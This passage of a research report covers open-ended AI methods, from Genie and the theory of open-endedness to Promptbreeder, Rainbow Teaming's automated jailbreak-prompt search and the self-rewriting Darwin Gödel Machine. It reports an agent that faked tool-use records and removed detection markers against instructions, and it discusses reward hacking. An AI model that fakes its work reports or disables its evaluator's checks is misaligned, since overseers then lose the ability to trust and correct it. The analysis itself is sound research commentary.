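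- **The action model** looks at the frames of a video so far and at the next frame, and has to describe the change between them with one of just eight codes. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and that code alone. With so few codes, each has to stand for something important, such as the character moving left.
- **The tokenizer** compresses the frames into a sequence of discrete symbols that are easier to predict than pixels.
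- **The dynamics model** takes the symbols for past frames and an action code, and predicts the symbols for the next frame.

To play, a person supplies a starting picture and picks one of the eight codes. The dynamics model produces the next frame, and the person picks again. At first nobody knows what each code does, but its effect stays much the same from one world to another, so a player can learn the codes like the buttons on an unfamiliar controller.

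The team collected more than 200,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games and filtered it down to 30,000 hours. The full model had 10.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its networks). It could turn photographs and children's sketches, including pictures unlike anything in its training data, into simple playable scenes. But it ran at only about one frame per second, and its worlds did not stay consistent for long because its memory held only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at the rate used in training.

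A generator like Genie could remove the limit that POET reached. Bruce and colleagues described the lack of rich and varied environments as one of the main limits on reinforcement learning, and Genie can generate a new world from any picture. Their evidence that it helps agents learn was indirect. They used the action model to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game, with action codes, and trained an agent to imitate the expert. With as few as 200 examples linking the codes to the game's real controls, the agent did as well as one that had seen the expert's actual actions. This shows that the codes are meaningful, but the agent did not learn inside a world Genie had generated.

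Genie also generates worlds without a goal, a score or any assurance that a goal would be reachable, so PLR or ACCEL could not choose among them until someone added an evaluator.

Genie 4, which Google DeepMind unveiled in October 2026, generates photorealistic worlds with sound in real time and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Google DeepMind suggests using it to create training environments for robots and agents, but details can drift in longer simulations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*.

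### From game levels to research problems

Choosing problems of the right difficulty also matters when training language models. In GRPO, a common training method, a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from the differences in score between attempts. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, it learns nothing. With eight attempts, the probability of this is less than 1% when the model's chance of success on each attempt is one half, and 92% when that chance is one in a hundred. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) cites two other 2026 papers that apply the idea, one on filtering problems by difficulty and one on reusing the prompts that provide the most training signal.

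A system that does research could choose experiments in a similar way. It would forecast each experiment's result and return to lines of work that beat the forecast. In the five-minute training task, if the system expected a program to score 0.996 bits per byte and it scored 0.990, the system would have reason to try more changes of that kind. The coin-toss problem would also apply, since an experiment with very noisy results would keep beating its forecast by chance.

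The compute required is a bigger obstacle. PLR and ACCEL find good levels by trying many and discarding most, which wastes too much compute when every trial is a training experiment. A research system therefore has to evaluate most ideas before running them, which those methods did not need to do.

Outside computing, a practical simulation may not exist. Jiang and colleagues noted in their first PLR paper that a completely faithful simulator for self-driving cars would require solving the driving problem itself, and that an agent in the real world often cannot start over.

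Games also have clear scores, so they leave less room for reward hacking than research does. Choosing research problems by positive value loss would make reward hacking worse. An agent that discovers a way to cheat on a problem does better than forecast, so the problem looks like a good one to practise. The agent would keep returning to it, and getting better at cheating, until the forecast rose to match its score.

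## The 2024 argument that superintelligence must be open-ended

Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL look for tasks that an agent has not mastered but can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) applies a similar idea to anything a system produces, from Go strategies to scientific papers. It defines open-endedness formally and argues that any superintelligence must be open-ended. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Rocktäschel was listed last. The paper appeared about two years before Recursive's launch and is the nearest thing to a theoretical case for the company's plan.

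### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. These can be designs, programs, papers or anything else. An observer outside the system uses the first t artifacts to predict a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ ] means the average over random outcomes. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

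**Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

**Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops studying at any point, there is always an artifact further ahead that is harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more artifacts makes any given later one easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who reads another lab's papers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each paper adds one new idea to all the earlier ones, and that the loss is the number of ideas in a paper that the student failed to predict.

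| Papers read so far | Loss on paper 3 | Loss on paper 4 | Loss on paper 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | already read | 1 | 2 |

The loss rises along each row, so the papers are novel, and falls down each column, so they are learnable.

A television showing random static fails on novelty. Once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static. A television that keeps switching to a new, arbitrary kind of noise surprises the observer at each switch, but it fails on learnability because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next. A program that settles on one answer and repeats it fails on novelty, because the observer soon predicts it perfectly.

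An earlier definition, in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), required only that an observer would always eventually find something new. The main addition in 2024 is learnability, which is meant to exclude meaningless novelty but does not exclude all of it. Suppose a walker tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right, and the observer predicts that the walker will be where it was last seen. The squared error of that prediction averages T − t, which gives exactly the numbers in the table. The random walk therefore meets both conditions for open-endedness, just as a growing body of ideas does.

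Hughes and colleagues suggest that observers may in practice need to subtract an estimate of irreducible randomness from the loss. That would exclude the walker, but someone would then have to decide which surprises in a lab's papers are due to chance and which are discoveries.

The novelty condition also sets no minimum for how much harder the artifacts must become to predict. A program that repeatedly prints a number, adding one random digit each time (0.7, 0.73, 0.738), meets both conditions under squared error, even though its output soon hardly changes.

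### Earlier systems

The Go program AlphaGo passes the test when the observers are human players. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it learned in training. These strategies included winning moves that professionals would rarely have played, and people improved by studying them. But AlphaGo is narrow, since playing Go against itself cannot lead it to discoveries that combine several fields.

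AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, counts as open-ended for about a month of training. Its new abilities then level off because the tasks are not rich enough and its neural network is too small. POET, which generates obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers on them, counts as open-ended until the walkers can solve every terrain its settings can describe. Each course differs a little from its parent, so the courses are new but an observer can follow how they change.

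AlphaGo is a surprising inclusion because it trains towards a fixed goal, winning, while Lehman and Stanley got their result by giving up the goal. The definition concerns only what a system produces, so even if a superintelligence must be open-ended in this sense, building one may not require an archive or novelty search.

### The observer and the time horizon

A system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. An observer who already knew the optimal strategy for Go would find nothing novel in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. An average player would find it novel but eventually could no longer learn from it.

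*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition but notes that it makes open-endedness subjective. Hughes and colleagues had anticipated this objection and gave two replies. The first is that researchers can measure open-endedness once they fix the observer, for instance by testing how well people predict a system's output. This is enough for an experiment, provided that the experimenters name the observer and the loss in advance. The second is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the simpler ones. No computer can carry out that method in full, so this reply will not settle a practical dispute.

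The time horizon is harder to test, because no experiment can show that artifacts will stay novel forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore also call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time τ. No system can strictly meet even this weaker definition, because it requires something to follow every artifact, and nothing follows the last one in a finite run. A practical test has to look for a rising trend in novelty, and a benchmark run like those Recursive published in June 2026 could at most show open-endedness for as long as it lasted.

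Knowing why a system keeps producing novelty would be better evidence that it will continue. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that researchers should examine the mechanisms behind open-endedness and not just try to quantify it, which is one side of an older dispute. Hughes and his co-authors consider measurement both possible and important. The two approaches are compatible, and both helped in the case of AdA, where measurements showed a plateau and the limits of its tasks and network explained it.

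### Why models trained on fixed data fail

Hughes and colleagues argue that a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended. Since the model learned the patterns in the dataset, an observer could learn them too. The observer could then predict the model's output as well as its randomness allows, and, as with the television static, later output would be no harder to predict than earlier output.

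But no person can learn all the patterns in a dataset the size of the internet. The paper concedes that foundation models may seem open-ended to people across a broad range of subjects, because human memory is limited. Similarly, increasingly advanced Wikipedia articles remain novel and learnable until the reader starts to forget the earlier ones. The paper therefore judges AlphaGo by what human players can predict and foundation models by what an ideal observer could predict. AlphaGo would not be open-ended to an ideal observer either. If humans judged both, the difference between AlphaGo and foundation models would be much smaller, although the paper adds that foundation models' limits show in narrower areas such as planning.

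The argument also applies only to a model that gets nothing new from outside. Hughes and colleagues point out that developers retrain models on new data, and that a model can combine ideas in its prompt in new ways if something external checks the results. They propose four overlapping ways to build on this.

- **Reinforcement learning.** An agent seeks out experiences it can learn from. Voyager, an early example, used a language model to set itself tasks in the game Minecraft and stored the skills that worked in a library for later use.
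- **Self-improvement.** A model criticises and revises its own output, tests it with tools, and learns from the results.
- **Task generation.** A program keeps tasks difficult but learnable, as POET and ACCEL did. The tasks could come from the web or from learned worlds like Genie's.
- **Evolutionary algorithms.** A language model makes the changes and helps select the results. Its changes to a program or a text can be meaningful, whereas older methods altered numbers at random.

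A language model can also serve as a "proxy observer" inside the system, predicting what people would find new and interesting. This would address two earlier problems: people had to choose the features for MAP-Elites by hand, and PLR had to try each level before scoring it.

### The argument for necessity

The case for open-endedness runs through most of the paper. Put in order, it has five steps.

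1. A superintelligence, by definition, can do a wide range of tasks better than any person.
2. People and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. A superintelligence must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.
4. Foundation models trained on fixed data are not open-ended, and larger datasets are unlikely to make them so.
5. The way to superintelligence is therefore to combine foundation models with open-ended algorithms.

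Whether step 3 follows depends on which tasks count. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence by performance alone. As a rough yardstick, a superintelligent system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A system could reach that level and then stop improving. Its tasks would include scientific research, so it would have to make discoveries that are new to people, but it would not have to keep making them forever. If step 3 doesn't require endless novelty, the novelty half of it is plausible, though close to true by definition.

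The learnability half of the argument is more doubtful. A superintelligence might make discoveries that nobody can follow, and Hughes and colleagues say that such a system would no longer be open-ended for human observers. It could still outperform every human scientist, and it would satisfy someone who, like Lem's apple-picking gardener, wants the results without needing to understand them. So a superintelligence might not be open-ended for people. The definition allows a more capable observer, such as another AI, but then the claim is no longer about what people can learn.

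The paper argues that safety also depends on people being able to follow an open-ended system's discoveries, because they cannot oversee what they do not understand. It warns that open-ended systems are hard to steer, since many have no clear objective to adjust and all are unpredictable by design. Their discoveries could be dangerous if misused, and society might not adapt in time. The paper considers solving these problems a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

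### Could scaling or reinforcement learning be enough?

Step 4 is more cautious than the paper's title. Hughes and colleagues accept that some body of data could in principle produce a superintelligence, and doubt only that anyone could efficiently collect it in advance. To keep producing things that are both novel and learnable, a system has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what its observer now knows. Scientists and inventors rarely write down in full how their ideas developed, so written records seldom preserve that process.

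The paper also predicted that improvement from scaling on passive data alone would "soon plateau". This is now hard to test because developers no longer rely on passive data alone. Genewein and colleagues agree that scaling up pretraining, the initial training on large datasets, is not enough. They report that later training stages, often with reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more, and that models also improve when they use more computation on each problem.

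These models do make discoveries. The results that Genewein and colleagues list include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model generated in one batch, many with proofs a computer can check. The 2024 paper's remark that foundation models are limited in discovering new knowledge is therefore out of date. Its main argument still holds, because the paper called for models that test their ideas against a source of evidence, and a proof checker is such a source.

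This makes step 5 weaker as a case for any particular company. Reinforcement learning is one of the paper's four routes, and every leading developer uses it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes from AlphaGo and similar systems that simply optimising a reward can produce strategies experts had not anticipated. It limits this conclusion to constrained problems and adds that the same creativity can turn into reward hacking when the reward only roughly measures what people want. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore be enough when the evaluator is good. The case for keeping an archive of stepping stones is stronger when a good final result requires steps that the evaluator scores badly.

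Scaling could also lead to superintelligence by increasing the number of AI copies. Genewein and colleagues suggest that millions of fast copies of a human-level AI might together outperform any human organisation, even if no single copy were a genius, though they leave open how many kinds of problems such groups could solve. Such a group would probably be open-ended in the way human science is, even if nobody designed it to be. Open-endedness could then be necessary for superintelligence but arise as a by-product of scaling, and Recursive's approach would be one option among several.

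The best support for a more deliberate approach is a thought experiment in the same report. A modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Cao and Yang (2026) argue similarly in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that AI systems search within and recombine concepts people have supplied, and rarely add new ones without being directed to. They mention a partial exception, DreamCoder, which turns recurring pieces of its programs into reusable functions, though only on a fixed range of tasks with a supplied evaluator. But neither argument shows that an open-ended algorithm would invent the missing concepts. The definition of open-endedness does not require new concepts, since a long enough series of recombinations could meet both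 its conditions.

### Novelty without value

People want discoveries that are useful as well as new. In *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) note that the standard definition of creativity requires both novelty and value. Hughes and colleagues leave value to the observer, who chooses a loss function that determines which features of an artifact are worth predicting. For example, a student reading a paper cares about the method and ignores the font.

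That choice determines which features matter, but not whether an artifact is useful. An observer who cares about protein structure could find an endless series of useless proteins both novel and learnable. The paper acknowledges this risk and calls for ways to direct open-ended systems towards useful results.

The most direct published objection comes from two Stanford researchers, Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They point out that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable strategies without learning anything that improves its performance. Their alternative measures how much an agent needs to know to earn a given reward ρ:

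B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A with average reward of at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I(θ; A) is the information the action carries about those facts. B(ρ) is the "bit-equivalent" of the reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

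A choice among eight slot machines fails this test because no level of reward requires more than the three bits it takes to identify a machine. Zhu and Van Roy give an example of an environment that passes. It is like an endless row of switches, where each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about one switch in six increases the reward. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can never use more than 100 bits. Zhu and Van Roy proved that an agent that gradually considers more switches can keep learning, and keep increasing its reward, at the required rate.

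This definition excludes novelty without benefit. It still allows improvements that shrink towards zero, because it requires steady growth in the information needed, not in the reward. Zhu and Van Roy proved that a variant of the switches is still open-ended although its average reward can never exceed 1. The definition covers only bandits, simple problems in which an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. It also needs a reward that reflects value immediately, an assumption that the search for stepping stones was meant to avoid. Cao and Yang give entropy and the gene as examples of concepts whose value became clear only through the theories and technologies they later made possible. They suggest that AI systems may need to keep apparently useless concepts until a use appears.

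A research system cannot pursue all of them, though. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue that a self-improving system must predict what it will learn from before using computing power on it. They doubt that a language model's sense of what interests people is enough to make that prediction, because an AI may learn most from different things than a person does.

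Past progress may be a better guide. Herrmann and Schmidhuber proved that, in a mathematical model where learning means finding shorter descriptions of data, expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. Experiments on three simple kinds of computing system showed the same pattern. If research behaves this way, a system should move resources away from lines of work that have stalled. An archive, by contrast, keeps old discoveries partly so that the search can return to them.

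## Language models that evolve prompts, attacks and their own code, 2023–2025

One of the four routes that Hughes and colleagues recommended in 2024 was evolution with a language model making the changes. Rocktäschel had helped build such a system in 2023, and in 2025 Clune's group built one that rewrote its own code.

A language model can change a program so that it still runs, whereas random changes to the text almost always break it. It can also judge qualities that no formula can score, such as how dangerous an answer is or how clear an explanation is, by comparing two answers and picking one. But like other evaluators, a model acting as a judge has flaws that a search can exploit.

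### Promptbreeder

The wording of a prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do, can change how often the model answers correctly. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an earlier program for improving prompts, made little progress after about three rounds. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) was designed to keep the search going by preserving variety and by evolving both the prompts and the instructions for changing them. Rocktäschel was one of its five authors.

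Each member of Promptbreeder's population has two task prompts and a mutation prompt. The model applies the task prompts to a question one after the other, and follows the mutation prompt to rewrite a task prompt.

1. **Start.** The model receives a short description of the task, a random mutation prompt such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and a random thinking style such as "Let's think step by step". Its reply becomes a task prompt. Promptbreeder repeats this until it has 50 members.
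2. **Test.** Each member answers 100 random training questions, and its score is the share it gets right.
3. **Compete.** Promptbreeder pairs the members at random. The higher scorer in each pair wins.
4. **Mutate.** A changed copy of the winner replaces the loser. Promptbreeder picks one of nine ways of making the change at random.
5. **Repeat.** A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

The basic change is

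P′ = LLM(M + P)

where P is the old task prompt, M is the mutation prompt, the plus sign joins the two texts, and LLM( ) is the model's reply. Other changes draw on more of the population's history. In one, the model sees a correct worked solution and has to guess the instruction that led to it. In another, it sees the current prompts and adds to the list. Because the model tended to copy the last items it saw, the researchers listed the prompts from worst to best but told the model the opposite, which made its suggestions more varied.

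The self-referential part applies the same operation to the mutation prompt:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is an instruction to summarise and improve the mutation prompt that follows it. Promptbreeder immediately uses the result, M′, to rewrite a task prompt, so a mutation prompt tends to survive if it produces task prompts that win. H and the procedure around it never change, so Promptbreeder can improve its mutation prompts but not the method it uses to improve them.

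The table compares Promptbreeder with APE and with Plan-and-Solve, a strong handwritten prompt that tells the model to plan before it answers. All three used Google's PaLM 2-L model, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Plan-and-Solve | APE | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.5% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 39.4% | 45.7% | 62.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.3% | 67.3% | 85.4% |
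| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 50.1% | 38.4% | 71.8% |

On a hate-speech test, a pair of long evolved prompts scored 89%, against 80% for a one-line handwritten prompt. But the winning prompt for GSM8K was little more than the word "SOLUTION". That prompt is useful to someone running PaLM 2-L, but it looks more like a quirk of that model than a discovery about how to solve maths problems.

A test of 100 questions is also noisy. If one prompt produces correct answers 83% of the time and another 80%, and each is tested on its own set of questions, the worse one will score at least as well about three times in ten. The search can therefore lose small improvements by chance, and running it longer does not fully solve this.

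When Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential operators one at a time, scores fell in nearly every case. The most valuable of these operators rewords the task description once, before evolution begins. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Promptbreeder found good prompts than that it got much better at finding them.

### Rainbow Teaming

Promptbreeder did not need a judge because GSM8K comes with correct answers, but safety testing needs one. Developers "red-team" a language model by writing prompts meant to make it respond harmfully. They need many different kinds of prompts because a model that resists one may fail on another. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) treated finding these prompts as a quality-diversity search. Rocktäschel, Jiang and Parker-Holder co-wrote the paper.

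The archive is a MAP-Elites grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination, such as fraud attempted through role play.

At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model called the Mutator rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, first for the kind of harm and then for the style. This reverses the order in MAP-Elites, which makes a change first and then measures where the result belongs. The program discards a new prompt that is too similar to its parent. Otherwise it sends the prompt to the target model, and another model, the Judge, compares the reply with the one given to the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply.

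Samvelyan and colleagues had the Judge compare replies instead of grading them because language models' comparisons match human judgments more often than their grades do. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt cannot score higher.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% worked against two other open models. Turning off the similarity filter raised success against the target from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much more alike. A search optimized only for success would have favored that version, though developers would have learned less from it about where their model was weak.

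Reusing stored prompts also helped. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch did worse, both on harmful requests and on trivia questions that the target would get wrong. On the trivia questions, it filled 90% of the archive, compared with 97% for the full method.

The Judge's reliability varied by subject. In the main safety tests, automatic classifiers agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, roughly 80% of the time. In a cybersecurity version, the automatic evaluator counted every prompt in the archive as a success, while human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target.

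For the retraining experiment, the researchers built 15 archives of attack prompts against a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts in 12 of the archives and tested it on the 300 in the other three. The success rate of those 300 attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. This overstates the retrained model's resistance to attack, because the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts and nobody had adapted them to the new version. When the researchers ran a fresh search against the retrained model, 39% of the resulting prompts worked, which is still far below 92%. Retraining lowered the model's scores on tests of maths and general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

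In his TechCrunch interview, Socher described rainbow teaming as two AIs that co-evolve over millions of rounds. The published experiment was much smaller and more one-sided. Each run had 2,000 steps, so even 15 runs would total 30,000. The target model stayed the same during each run, and the researchers retrained it once. On the attacking side, only the archive of prompts changed, not the model. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between attack and retraining, which would be closer to what Socher described, would make the target more robust still, but they did not test this.

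### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Promptbreeder improved the prompts given to a model, and Rainbow Teaming produced data for retraining a model. Neither system changed the program that ran its search.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* had described a program without that limit in 2003. The program could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it had proved that the change would help. But such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system. For example, whether a coding agent benefits from a new search tool depends on how its language model happens to use the tool.

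*Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. The DGM starts with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. The agent has one tool that runs commands and another that views or overwrites whole files. The DGM then repeats five steps.

1. **Choose a parent** from the archive of agents.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a programmer.
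3. **Rewrite.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The result is a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt a larger set.
5. **Store.** Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as the parent is proportional to

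weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours agents that score well, and the second favours agents that the search has explored little. For three invented agents, the chances are as follows.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
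| A | 20% | 4 | 0.009 | 2% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 67% |
| C | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 31% |

Agent C has the best score, but B is twice as likely to be chosen as the parent because it has no offspring yet. Agent A keeps a small chance of being chosen in case it turns out to be a stepping stone.

### Results of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The researchers used real problems from Python software projects (SWE-bench Verified) and programming exercises in six languages (Polyglot). After the search had produced 80 new agents, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot set, most of which the search had never used, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

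The changes were ones a human programmer might have made. The agent learned to view part of a file and to replace a single passage without overwriting the rest. It also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the agent that scored highest on SWE-bench had scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line.

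Zhang and colleagues compared the full DGM with three reduced versions, each of which removed something.

| Version | Which agent does the rewriting | How the search picks a parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | none | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | the parent | weighted chance, from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | always the starting agent | weighted chance, from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
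| Greedy | the parent | always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | the parent | always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fixed-improver row matters most for recursive self-improvement. When the starting agent rewrote others but never improved itself, the gain on SWE-bench was 19 points, versus 30 for the DGM. The 11-point difference is the evidence that improved agents were also better at making improvements. The DGM's agents also broke less often, with 51% still able to edit code, compared with 33% when the improver stayed the same.

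The comparison gave each version the same number of attempts, but not the same budget. A DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the fixed-improver and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. With equal spending, the fixed improver could have made roughly twice as many attempts. That might not have closed the gap, since its progress slowed early, but nobody tested it. Evaluation probably accounted for most of the DGM's cost. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing the roughly 41 working agents on that many tasks would have cost about $14,000.

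Evidence from other systems on whether an archive helps is mixed. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which rewrites its own code but keeps no varied archive, went from 17% to 53% on a different sample of SWE-bench tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared archive-based search with building on the best program so far, with the same number of generated programs for each. Archive-based search was competitive but did not perform best on every task.

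### What stayed frozen

The DGM's "self-improvement" meant better tools and working methods for its agents, while the language model inside them remained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method for choosing parents, the instructions for diagnosing failures and the tests also stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues proposed letting a future version rewrite its own training script, but they did not attempt this because training large models takes so much computing power.

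Some of the DGM's improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent 59.5%. The newer model did no better than the old one until it had better tools. The Polyglot agent, evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, did not transfer nearly as well. Its lead over the starting agent fell to 1.3 and 1.2 points with the two Claude models, or about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but it suggests that much of the Polyglot gain came from compensating for o3-mini's weaknesses.

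The agents could also have cheated on SWE-bench, because the model that diagnosed failures could see the hidden tests for the failed task. The researchers read the agents' changes and found no answers copied from those tests. The SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's 14.2%, and answers copied from SWE-bench would not explain that gain.

The researchers did find reward hacking in a smaller experiment. Claude sometimes faked records of using a tool, including results for tests it had never run, and the researchers set the DGM to fix this. Their program added special markers to the log whenever an agent used a real tool, then searched the model's own text for the same markers, which would show that it was imitating a tool call. One agent reached a perfect score after only two rewrites by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. The fake records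 continued, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. The best honest agent scored 1.67 out of 2. This happened with the checking code hidden from the agents, and they cheated more often when they could see it.

GV, an investor in Recursive, reports in *Recursive Superintelligence* that four of the company's employees co-wrote the DGM paper with Clune. GV does not name them, but Clune had only four co-authors on the paper, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Robert Lange. If GV's count is right, Recursive has hired the whole team.

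### What the successors changed

Later systems each made something adjustable that the DGM had kept fixed, beginning with the choice of parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which researchers at KAUST in Saudi Arabia built in 2025, judges an agent by the pooled results of its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks and agent B 35%, but B's descendants solve 45% and A's only 30%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine will usually build on B.

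In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can base a rewrite on a comparison of the same agent on two tasks, or of two agents on the same task, as well as on a single failure. The DGM looks at only one failure at a time, which makes it hard to tell a general weakness from a problem with one task. If one agent solves a task that another fails, the failing agent studies the successful attempt and adapts what worked. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same agent code reached 96.9% with a stronger model. These scores are far above the DGM's, but the system also started from a much higher score, so they do not show how much of the difference came from the method.

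Later work let the system edit its own procedure for making improvements. In the DGM, an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because both consist of editing code, but getting better at a task like reviewing papers doesn't have this effect. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Clune also co-authored, therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes improvements into one program, which can rewrite both. In runs on paper review and robot training, the system gave itself a memory of earlier attempts and a tool for tracking which changes had worked.

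They then tested whether these additions helped on a different task. Two improvers each got 50 attempts at building an agent to grade answers to maths olympiad problems, and neither could change itself during the test. The original improver's best agent scored 0%, while the best agent built by the improver from the earlier runs scored 63%. This is close to the fair test of recursive improvement, in which the old and new versions get the same budget for the next rewrite. The starting agent scored zero only because it did not answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from simply fixing that.

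The advantage also shrank with time. Given 200 attempts to improve itself, the system reached 64% with the earlier additions and 61% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The head start saved time but did not clearly improve the final result. The researchers say their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other results suggest that the benefit depends on how good the improver is initially. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the improver fixed lowered the final SWE-bench score by only 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model, compared with 11 points for the DGM. One plausible reason is that newer models already write good code with simple tools, so better tools add less. If so, this form of self-improvement will become less valuable as models improve, unless it extends to improving the models themselves.

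In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period so that scores from that period can be compared. This design is closer to Socher's two co-evolving AIs than Rainbow Teaming was, and it lets the search work on papers and proofs, which have no ready-made test. AIDE² (2026) keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

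*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) let a model change its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) instead of keeping them frozen. The model, which had 27 billion parameters, received its weights, its graded answers to maths problems, and the ability to run itself. It edited some of the weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model's best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. In five of the eight sessions under that procedure, the model finally withdrew its edit. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves.

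### The AI Scientist

The DGM could change itself, but it worked only on programming tasks that people had prepared. The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, covered much more of a researcher's job. It used language models to propose an idea in machine learning, write the code, run the experiments, and produce a complete paper, which another model then reviewed. Cong Lu, Lange and Clune worked on both systems. The AI Scientist did not use its findings to rewrite itself, so producing a good paper did not improve the next one.

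The system also needed a way to recognise a good paper, which is harder than running a program's tests. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the reviewer from the system's second version matched the real accept-or-reject decision on 63% of test papers, and the typical hyperagent run matched it on 71%.

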